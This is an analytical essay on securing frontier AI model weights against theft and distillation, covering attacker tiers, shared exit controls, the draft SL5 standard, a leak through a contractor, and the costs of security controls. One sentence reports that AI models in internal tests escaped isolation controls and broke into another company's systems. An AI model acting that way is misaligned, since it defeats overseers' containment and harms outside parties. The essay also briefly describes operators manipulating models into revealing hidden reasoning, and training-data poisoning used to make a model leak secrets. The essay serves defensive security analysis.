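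The experiment's participants were students playing for about $25, who may not behave like intelligence agencies, and its four targets were identical, whereas real paths differ in cost. But the experiment points to a problem for anyone who learns from attacks. In the iterated weakest-link model, each attack shows where the defences are weakest. If attackers choose their targets at random, defenders learn little from an attack about which target is weakest, and reinforcing the one that was hit may not help against the next attack.

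A developer can't change the thickness of a wall every day, but it can vary when guards patrol, which accounts it audits and which logs its staff read closely. Such variation helps only if the attacker can't see the current arrangement. In the experiment, the attacker couldn't, because both sides chose at the same time. An intruder who can read the security team's schedule will wait for a day when nobody is checking the path they want to use.

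## Open routes and shared steps at an AI developer

How much a developer gains by closing one path depends on how many others the attacker has. The fullest public count comes from RAND, which asked experts to score 38 attack vectors for each tier of attacker, from OC1 (an amateur with $1,000) to OC5 (a state's top-priority operation with $1 billion). A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of making the vector work, and a score of 5 means more than an 80% chance. RAND sorts the vectors into nine categories, such as stolen login details, supply chains and physical access. Counting the scores gives these totals.

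| Tier | Vectors with at least a 60% chance | Categories those vectors fall in | Vectors with more than a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OC2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| OC3 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| OC4 | 18 | 8 | 37 |
| OC5 | 29 | 9 | 38 |

The two best options for a lone professional attacker (OC2) are exploiting unpatched software and deceiving staff. A developer can make both much harder with measures that RAND requires at SL2, including frequent updates, physical login keys and e-mail security tools. The attacker would still have 13 vectors, each with a 20% to 60% chance of success.

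A top-priority state operation has 29 good attack vectors, including zero-days, wiretaps, planted employees and armed break-ins. Suppose that each vector works 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that an attacker can try them all. An attacker with two vectors succeeds at least once 91% of the time, and closing one lowers this to 70%. An attacker with 29 is almost certain to succeed, and their chance stays above 99% until the developer has closed 26 of them.

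### How far to trust the counts

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They agreed fairly well about amateurs, lone professionals and syndicates but much less about states, so the figure of 2 is more reliable than the figure of 29.

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security. The counts show how many vectors a frontier developer has to deal with, and it has presumably closed some of them already.

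Each score also covers a single step, which RAND counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A theft that needs three steps, each with a 70% chance of working, succeeds only about 34% of the time if the attacker gets one try at each.

The OC3 figure combines different attackers, because RAND scored each vector for whoever in the tier is best at it. A criminal syndicate may be good at finding zero-days and an employee may already have useful access, but few attackers would have all 13 options.

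The scores are probably too low for some attacks that AI has since made easier. RAND said seven vectors could change very quickly, including deceiving staff and all five AI-specific vectors, but it did not include finding zero-days. It gave a lone professional a 20% to 40% chance of finding them, and a professional with a model like Claude Mythos Preview would surely do better.

### Why the security levels are bundles

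Each of RAND's security levels includes every control from the levels below it. RAND generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack vector that the measure blocks. By that rule, SL2 has to deal with 15 vectors, SL3 with 29 and SL4 with 37.

The levels have to build on one another because a more capable attacker can still use simple methods. An intelligence agency can send a phishing e-mail as easily as an amateur. If a developer buys advanced hardware protection but leaves old software unpatched, the agency will attack the old software.

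For the same reason, spending on only half of a level's extra measures may add very little protection. If a developer at SL3 adopts half of the extra measures in SL4, an OC4 operation can look for a path that the missing half would have blocked. RAND therefore advises organisations to have mature controls at one level before they invest in the next. It makes an exception for those that must climb several levels within a few years, which should start early on measures that take a long time to put in place.

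Implementing half of a security level still helps against attackers who fall between two tiers, since RAND describes the tiers as thresholds on a continuum. It can also help a lot against one type of attacker. SL3 combines the measures needed against insiders with those needed against outside syndicates, and these only partly overlap, so a developer could buy most of the protection against insiders without buying all of SL3.

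However, it is hard to know which half to choose. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which ones provide most of the protection. Counting the attack paths each control affects offers some guidance, because a control that affects every path should be worth more than one that affects a single path.

### One control on every path

Once the three paths in the invented example (trickery, exploits and bribery) are tied, a dollar spent on separate controls raises the cost of theft by only 33 cents. But all three paths end in the same way, with the thief copying the weights out at a cost of $0.1 million. If a dollar of spending adds a dollar to the cost of that step, it adds a dollar to every path at once:

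cost of theft = cost of the shared step + cost of the cheapest way to reach it

To make theft cost an attacker $10 million, the developer would have to spend $25.8 million on separate controls but only $9.8 million on the shared step. The advantage grows with the number of paths. If *k* paths cost the attacker the same amount and separate controls are equally effective on each, a shared control is the better purchase unless it costs more than *k* times as much as one separate control with the same effect.

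A shared control also helps against people who are already inside. The same $9.8 million spent on the exit raises the cost for a senior researcher with access to the weights from $0.1 million to $9.9 million.

Copying the weights out is a promising step to control because frontier weights fill terabytes, whereas a training method or a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND's recommendations include three kinds of control that rely on the size of the weights or on how rarely anyone needs to handle them directly.

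### Fewer copies and fewer people

From SL2 upwards, RAND asks developers to keep the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Each extra copy adds routes to the weights and another way to take them out. If a developer has copies in three data centres but guards the exits of only two, a thief can avoid the exit controls by stealing the copy in the third.

The number of people with access matters in a similar way. Suppose each person who can access the weights has a 0.5% chance of being willing to sell them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is about 10% with 20 people and 63% with 200. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

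Keeping fewer stored copies of a model's weights still leaves the copies in use. A developer that serves millions of customers has to load the weights onto chips in many places, and a customer or supplier that runs the model on its own machines has a copy too. A thief can also concentrate on the systems and people that still have access to the weights.

### Narrow interfaces

Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost no uses of AI, even by a developer's own researchers, require direct access to the weights. A researcher can prompt the model, or ask for a version trained on new data, and get the result through software that provides no way to copy the weights.

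RAND requires such interfaces from SL3 upwards and wants them to contain as little code as possible. The interfaces make the number of people with access less important, because 200 people who can only query the model may be less dangerous than 20 who can open the weights file.

Someone who maintains the interface or the machines behind it, or an outsider who finds a flaw in its code, may still get around it. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the most important points and asks for specialised hardware on every external interface.

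An attacker can also try to work out the weights from the model's answers, which RAND calls model extraction. Brundage notes that badly designed interfaces have let people steal parts of a model this way, though he thinks the problem is solvable. RAND's experts gave extraction at most a 20% chance of succeeding for amateurs, professionals and syndicates, and 40% to 60% for a state's top-priority operation.

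### A speed limit on the way out

At SL4, RAND adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief who has broken into everything else still has to wait:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights / permitted rate

The table applies this to a hypothetical two-terabyte model, assuming about four bytes per token and a thief who can use the whole connection.

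| Permitted rate | Time to copy the weights | Text the model can send out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 2.5 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 25,000 tokens a second |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 2,500 tokens a second |

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and wouldn't work anyway. The table suggests that how well the limits work depends on what the model is for. A small research team might manage with 2,500 tokens a second, and at that rate a thief would need years to extract the weights. A popular public service needs so much capacity that a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers might get them out in days.

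The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Storing each number with a quarter of the precision cuts the time to a quarter, though the model may work less well. A thief who controls several exits can send a different part of the file through each, so the limit has to cover their combined output.

A speed limit works best with monitoring, because the delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. Intruders who stayed hidden as long as those in the BRICKSTORM cases, more than a year on average, could copy the whole file even at 100 kilobytes a second. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

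### When the exit becomes the weakest link

A developer that relies on one shared control can lose almost everything if that control fails. Suppose the developer in the example has $9.8 million to spend, and an attacker then finds a way to bypass the exit control for $50,000.

| How the developer spends $9.8m | Expected cost of theft | Cost once the attacker can get around the exit control |
|---|---|---|
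| All on the exit | $10m | $0.15m |
| Half on the exit, half on levelling the three paths | $7.9m | $3.0m |
| All on levelling the three paths | $4.7m | $4.6m |

Putting all the money into the exit gives the best result if the control works and by far the worst if it doesn't, because the thief then pays only $0.1 million to trick an engineer and reach the weights, plus the $50,000. Splitting the money gives up some expected protection for a defence that still holds if one control turns out not to work. The right share for the exit therefore depends on how confident the developer is in that control.

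OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal security tests, its models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems.

### A draft standard for stopping states

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a design built largely around shared steps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

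The design puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that needs access to them, such as the chips that train and run the model. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, which is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt.

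Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to get useful work through such a narrow exit. A model could do its reasoning inside the enclave and send out only its conclusions. It could also send out an experiment plan for a less capable model to carry out elsewhere on the network.

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues say, the developer must use other controls. They have not yet decided what the limit should be.

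Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that someone carries. This may rule out training one model across several distant sites, which involves exchanging large amounts of data. One speculative idea is to exchange the data once a day by courier. The couriers and the people who approve their trips would then be a second way for data to leave, so they would need to be as well protected as the hardware limit.

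The design guards against some failures of a single control. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that hold the enclaves. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device should not expose it.

Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or physically attacks the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial suppliers generally do not claim to stop physical attacks. Adding these protections to a chip takes years.

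The design suits a model that a developer uses for its own research, because a network without outside connections can't serve the public. If the developer also sells access to the same weights from ordinary data centres, a thief can target those data centres instead of the enclaves.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late for the models it most wants to protect, those that can automate AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, such models will probably exist before developers reach SL5.

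### Which attackers developers plan for

A developer's promise to protect model weights means little unless the developer says which attackers it covers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a set of safeguards called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, including security measures intended to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

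The same month, Anthropic narrowed the promise in version 2.2 of the policy, which said the ASL-3 security standard did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by any insider compromised by a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 has to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so Anthropic's standard covered fewer attackers.

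A company that says openly which attackers it cannot stop helps customers and governments judge the remaining risk, but those attackers may have the easiest way in. RAND's experts gave an ordinary intelligence operation a 60% to 80% chance of some success with bribery at a company with basic security, so a state that fails to break in through software may well recruit an employee instead.

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it said that some safeguards it had once imagined for later models would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its example was making models highly robust against misuse by states, a different problem from theft but one that involves the same opponents.

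Companies also have commercial reasons to spend less on security than the public might want. Brundage points out that a theft that never becomes public may harm national security without hurting the company. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. OpenAI has also asked governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control.

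RAND expects that SL5, the highest security level, will probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### A way in through a contractor

An incident in April 2026 showed how little effort it can take to use an overlooked path. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) draws on Bloomberg's reporting to describe how a small group from a private online chat began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

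One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group then guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly didn't need a zero-day or a bribe. It relied on access through one outside company and information from another, which shows why RAND asks for suppliers to be as secure as the developer.

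Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond those systems or affected its own core systems.

The group used the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights. Copying would have been harder to undo, because Anthropic can cut off a user but cannot recall a copied file. A hardware limit on output would not have stopped the group, which received the same kind of answers as any permitted customer. Shared controls on the weights leave this route open, so a developer that wants to restrict who uses a model also needs controls on accounts and suppliers.

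RAND's experts had given amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20% chance of success through a supplier with access to information. One incident doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because many others may have tried and failed. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

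Lindner also inferred that if an online chat group could get in, China must have done so already. He offered no direct evidence. The inference is reasonable about China's ability, because a state can do whatever amateurs can, but it doesn't show that China tried.

### Is it worth trying to keep states out?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies cannot stop theft by sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. One reason for their view is that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. They can also point to a long record of failures. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management, and Israel and the United States used Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's heavily protected nuclear site at Natanz. Stuxnet reportedly cost around $1 billion, which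 is the budget RAND gives an OC5 operation.

The doomers also argue that a company could not accept security that slowed its research by half, or that annoyed researchers enough to make them leave for a rival. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Under the doomers' argument, requiring government clearances would also shut out many of the foreign researchers American developers depend on.

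Brundage accepts much of this but would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models. These are huge, rarely need direct handling and can be kept in a system that limits what leaves it. He would not try to keep every research idea secret, because ideas are easy to remember and pass on. He wants several people to approve any transfer out of the data centre, and well-funded testers to attack the system repeatedly.

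Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure internet traffic as evidence that strong protection is possible. Governments keep nuclear weapons ready for use but have prevented terrorists from obtaining one. Companies routinely protect keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though billions of people depend on those keys every day.

Warheads and private keys are both easier to protect than model weights. A stolen warhead is missing afterwards, but weights can be copied without removing the original file. A private key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device that does little else, whereas a frontier model has to run on many chips that engineers constantly update.

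The record of failures is also less decisive than it looks. It shows that states can get into almost any network, but a thief who wants the weights must also get terabytes out. The theft of the clearance applications shows that attackers can remove large amounts of data from an ordinary network. It is weaker evidence about a network with hardware that limits outbound data. But Thiergart and colleagues' design is still a draft, so it has no record against real attackers.

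Brundage responds to concerns about cost by arguing that companies do not have to solve the problem separately. Governments and donors could pay for research and for free, well-tested designs that every developer could use. His priorities include confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but both RAND and Brundage judged it not yet ready for full-scale use.

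Even someone who expects a top-priority state operation to succeed has good reason to buy shared controls, because these also make attacks harder for criminal syndicates, insiders and less determined intelligence agencies, and cost less than separate controls on every path. The doomers' argument is stronger against the most disruptive parts of SL5, which add little if the only attacker they are meant to stop gets through anyway.

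Brundage aims to make stealing a model's weights cost much more than recreating them, not to make theft impossible. Even a well-funded attacker would then do better to build its own model.

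## When more controls stop raising the cost of theft

An attacker who can build an equivalent model for $4 million will not pay $5 million to steal one, and raising the cost of theft to $10 million makes no further difference to them. Building a model is an outside route, meaning a way to get the same benefit that the developer's controls do not touch. Controls stop raising the attacker's cost once the cheapest remaining route is an outside one:

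cost of the benefit = minimum of (cost of theft, cost of the cheapest outside route)

In the invented example, theft costs $0.2 million by trickery, $1 million by software exploits and $3 million by bribery. Suppose an outside route costs $4 million, and the developer evens out its defences by always strengthening the cheapest path.

| Levelled spending | Cost of theft | Cost of the outside route | What the attacker has to pay |
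|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.2m | $4m | $0.2m |
| $0.8m | $1m | $4m | $1m |
| $4.8m | $3m | $4m | $3m |
| $7.8m | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| $25.8m | $10m | $4m | $4m |

The first $7.8 million of security spending raises the attacker's cost twentyfold and shuts out anyone with less than $4 million to spend. The next $18 million adds nothing if the outside route would serve the attacker equally well. A control on the exit, which all three paths share, would raise the attacker's cost to the same limit for $3.8 million, but no further.

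### Training a copy on the model's answers

The best-documented outside route is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

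Commercial campaigns can be thousands of times larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more, according to The Standard.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
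|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |

The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy customer could easily match. Anthropic therefore tries to spot campaigns by looking for similar requests across many accounts. If each exchange cost the distiller ten cents (an invented price), the campaign would have cost about $2.9 million, well within the budget of an ordinary intelligence operation.

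These counts are allegations by the company that owns the model. SCSP, a US policy group, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified them. But other American developers describe similar activity, and Just Security reports that Google found extraction attempts against its Gemini models. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

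China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson describing distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects to the fake accounts and the copying of a competitor's model without permission. This dispute affects the cost of theft only through the risk to the distiller. That risk was low in June, when US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

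Controls on the weights do not stop distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated its models into revealing their protected reasoning, which a model normally keeps out of its answer. The operators needed only the access that customers have. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database, and keeping the weights in a sealed building would not have stopped them.

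### Making distillation more expensive

Developers can make this route harder, but distillers adapt. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

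Later defences seem to have worked better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

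If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about two attempts per success at the first rate and 500 at the second. Real distillers may need fewer, because they can search for an attack OpenAI did not test and then use only that one.

Better defences against distillation make it more worthwhile to guard the weights. If distillers in the example get only a tenth as much data per dollar, and data is their main expense, distillation costs about $40 million instead of $4 million. Theft is then cheaper for anyone who can do it for less than $40 million. A developer that blocks distillation but guards its weights poorly may therefore push an attacker from distilling the model to stealing it.

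### Know-how and the people who have it

A rival can also copy the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing, so someone who stole a year of progress could train a model for $1 billion instead of about $2.8 billion.

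They list 44 attack vectors for stealing such know-how, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six include spying on offices from outside or inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into a seemingly innocent conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The 20 experts consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. Each expert answered only yes or no on whether each method was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. The score therefore reflects how many experts thought a method feasible, not how likely it is to succeed. Only one of the 20 specialised in AI research, so the group may have been better at judging whether an engineer would reveal information than whether an attacker could use it.

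Limits on outgoing data protect ideas much less than they protect model weights. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A rival can also hire someone who knows the idea. Former employees keep what they learned and may not realise that part of it is a company secret, though a confidentiality agreement can discourage them from sharing it.

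Know-how is a poor substitute for weights if the attacker has no chips, data or engineers to use it with. For a rival developer that has all three, know-how may be more useful than the weights because it can improve several generations of models. Such a rival may also be able to acquire it legally by hiring people who have it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer who thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights than its know-how might protect the weights against ordinary state operations but the know-how only against lone professionals. This approach makes sense against an attacker who needs a finished model. But a well-equipped rival would take the know-how instead, and most of the extra spending on the weights would not affect that rival.

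### Waiting, building and using the law

An attacker who is in no hurry can wait for someone to publish a model that is almost as good. Chinese companies have released dozens of open models, according to DW, which reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. An attacker who can use an openly released model gets the weights without breaking in, and the main drawback is the wait.

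SCSP gives a rough idea of how long the wait might be, using an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points. The value of waiting can therefore rise and fall within a year.

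Building a model costs far more, though how much depends on what the builder already owns. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A company with idle chips could pay closer to $5.6 million, plus the cost of its experiments, while a newcomer would have to buy the hardware. A thief also needs some chips to run the stolen model, so only the hardware beyond that counts as a cost of building.

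A state willing to spend an OC5 budget of $1 billion on theft could consider building a model instead, especially since it could reuse the chips and trained staff for the next one. If the developer knew both costs exactly, making theft slightly more expensive than building would be enough against an attacker who would accept either. The developer doesn't know them exactly, so Brundage's aim of making theft cost much more than building leaves a margin in case it has overlooked an attack path or misjudged its cost.

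Governments can also use their legal power over people and companies to obtain model weights. The Standard reported that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026 because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models worldwide. The department was not trying to obtain the weights, but the episode shows how much a government can change what a developer does with a model without breaking into its systems.

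A state that can order a developer or supplier to hand over the weights may need to pay only legal fees to get them. Stronger firewalls do not raise that cost, but the developer can raise it by keeping copies outside the state's jurisdiction or by ensuring that a supplier cannot decrypt the copy it holds. Foreign investors can also demand access if a company comes to depend on their money, though their leverage is weaker.

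### Who would accept a substitute

Raising the cost of stealing the weights above the cost of distillation may still be worthwhile, because a distilled copy is usually weaker than the original and some attackers may not settle for one. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. OpenAI compared two versions of one student model, training the first on a stronger model's full reasoning and the second on only the summaries and answers that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, 新智元 reported. OpenAI has an interest in showing that hiding the reasoning works, but the result is plausible because the second version had less to learn from.

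Outsiders also get a distilled copy late, because they cannot distil a model until they can use it. If the developer keeps the model for internal research, outsiders would have to break in before they could distil it.

Distillers also depend on continued access to better models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor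 among several.

These weaknesses raise the ceiling on useful security spending. Let *W* be what the weights are worth to an attacker, *S* what the substitute is worth and *A* what the substitute costs. The attacker prefers theft as long as its profit, *W* minus the cost of theft, is larger than *S* − *A*. They therefore switch to the outside route when

cost of theft = *A* + (*W* − *S*)

Suppose the weights are worth $10 million to the attacker and the outside route still costs $4 million.

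| Value of the substitute to the attacker | Cost of theft at which they stop stealing | Levelled spending needed | What they do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $4m | $7.8m | Take the outside route |
| $8m | $6m | $13.8m | Take the outside route |
| $5m | $9m | $22.8m | Take the outside route |
| Less than $4m | $10m | $25.8m | Give up |

An attacker who considers the copy half as good as the weights will therefore pay up to $9 million to steal them, even though the copy costs only $4 million. In the last row, the copy is worth less than it costs, so the outside route doesn't affect the ceiling.

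How much extra protection for model weights deters an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes researchers who train small, specialised models that can run locally on limited computing power. A distilled model may be all they want, in which case guarding the weights more heavily would barely affect them. A company that wants to sell a cheaper chatbot might also accept a slightly weaker copy.

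A state that wants an unreleased model's abilities a year before anyone else would value a copy of last year's model much less. Some attackers need the exact weights. For example, someone looking for hidden flaws in a model that a bank relies on would learn more from that model than from an imitation.

The ceiling also falls as the developer's lead shrinks. When rivals are about to publish something just as good, *S* approaches *W* and *A* approaches zero, so even cheap controls may make theft pointless. The same weights could have justified much more protection six months earlier. Buildings and specialised chips take years to prepare, so the developer must choose them based on the lead it expects to have when they are ready.

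### Controls that get in the way

Extra controls can also stop helping because of how they interact with the company's other defences. Böhme and Moore's model included a cost for each pair of defences that someone has to make work together. A new control may also weaken an old one. For instance, encrypting internal traffic can hide an intruder from network monitoring software. If the encryption adds $1 million to the cost of an attack but removes the $2 million that monitoring had added, the attack becomes $1 million cheaper.

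A security product can even provide a new path, as the zero-days in security and networking equipment have shown.

Staff also create ways in for attackers when the approved way of working is too slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a finding that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and warn that researchers may keep code and documents on personal devices. If a strict new rule gave each of a developer's 200 researchers an independent 1% chance of keeping an unauthorised copy of their login details, there would be an 87% chance that at least one copy existed. The cost of theft could then fall to the cost of stealing a laptop.

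AI coding assistants can undo restrictions in a similar way. A company may divide its research into compartments so that no employee sees all of it, then give everyone an assistant that can search the entire codebase. The assistant can then show an engineer a restricted method in a suggested line of code. At the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban assistants that run outside the company's own systems, which prevents this but deprives engineers of a useful tool.

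### When security costs more than theft

Lost research can cost much more than the controls themselves. A control is worth buying only if

fall in the chance of theft × loss from theft > price of the control + value of the research it prevents

If a developer does $10 billion of research a year, a control that slows the work by 2% costs it $200 million a year. In the earlier example, a syndicate and an intelligence agency together had a 15% chance of attacking each year, and a theft would cost $1 billion. A control that stopped them both would save $150 million a year on average, so the developer would be better off without it even if it were free to install. If a theft would cost $5 billion, the same control would save $750 million a year and be well worth having. A government that counted the harm to national security might use the larger figure for the same theft.

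Delay can also use up the lead that makes the weights valuable. If a control slows research by 10%, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. A developer three months ahead of an equally fast rival would lose its lead in two and a half years, even if no one stole the weights.

This limit comes sooner for know-how than for weights. Few people need to handle a weights file directly, but researchers need to talk to one another. The measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for protecting know-how from a state's top-priority operations include travel restrictions, on-site housing and a ban on remote work. Under these measures, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often requires people to combine ideas from several areas.

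The experts disagreed strongly about measures like these. Most on both sides accepted that stopping a state would require them and that they would be very disruptive, but they differed over whether the know-how was worth that much disruption. The answer depends on how long the know-how would stay secret anyway, since some ideas give their owner an advantage of only a few weeks before someone else finds them.

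### A test for the next control

A developer can check whether another control would raise an attacker's cost by asking:

1. Which route is cheapest for this attacker now, including outside routes?
2. Does the control make that route more expensive?
3. What is the cheapest route that the control does not touch?

The answer to the third question limits how much the control can raise the attacker's cost. If the control adds $5 million to the cheapest route, but an unaffected route costs only $1 million more than the cheapest one originally did, the attacker's cost rises by only $1 million.

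Suppose the developer in the example has already spent $4.8 million, so that trickery, exploits and bribery would each cost the attacker $3 million. The outside route would cost $4 million and serve the attacker equally well.

| Next control | What it adds | Cheapest route afterwards | Rise in the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail filter | $2m to trickery | Exploits or bribery, $3m | $0 |
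| Distillation defences | $10m to the outside route | Any of the three thefts, $3m | $0 |
| Exit control | $5m to all three thefts | Outside route, $4m | $1m |
| Exit control and distillation defences | Both of the above | Any of the three thefts, $8m | $5m |

As with tied paths, the developer should test controls in combination as well as individually. The distillation defences look useless when tested alone, but they add $4 million to the attacker's cost once the exit control is in place.

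It should also repeat the test for each attacker it wants to stop. An e-mail filter does not stop a researcher who already has access, and distillation defences do not stop a thief who needs the exact weights. The rise in the cost of theft has to be large enough to change what at least one of these attackers does, and it has to justify the money and research time spent on the control.

Often the developer will not know which route is cheapest. It may do better to pay a red team to look for cheap routes, or to strengthen a step that every theft has to pass through, than to add another control to a route it already understands. If the cheapest route for every attacker it wants to stop is an outside one, more protection for the weights will not help, and the developer should spend the money on making that route more expensive or on its research.
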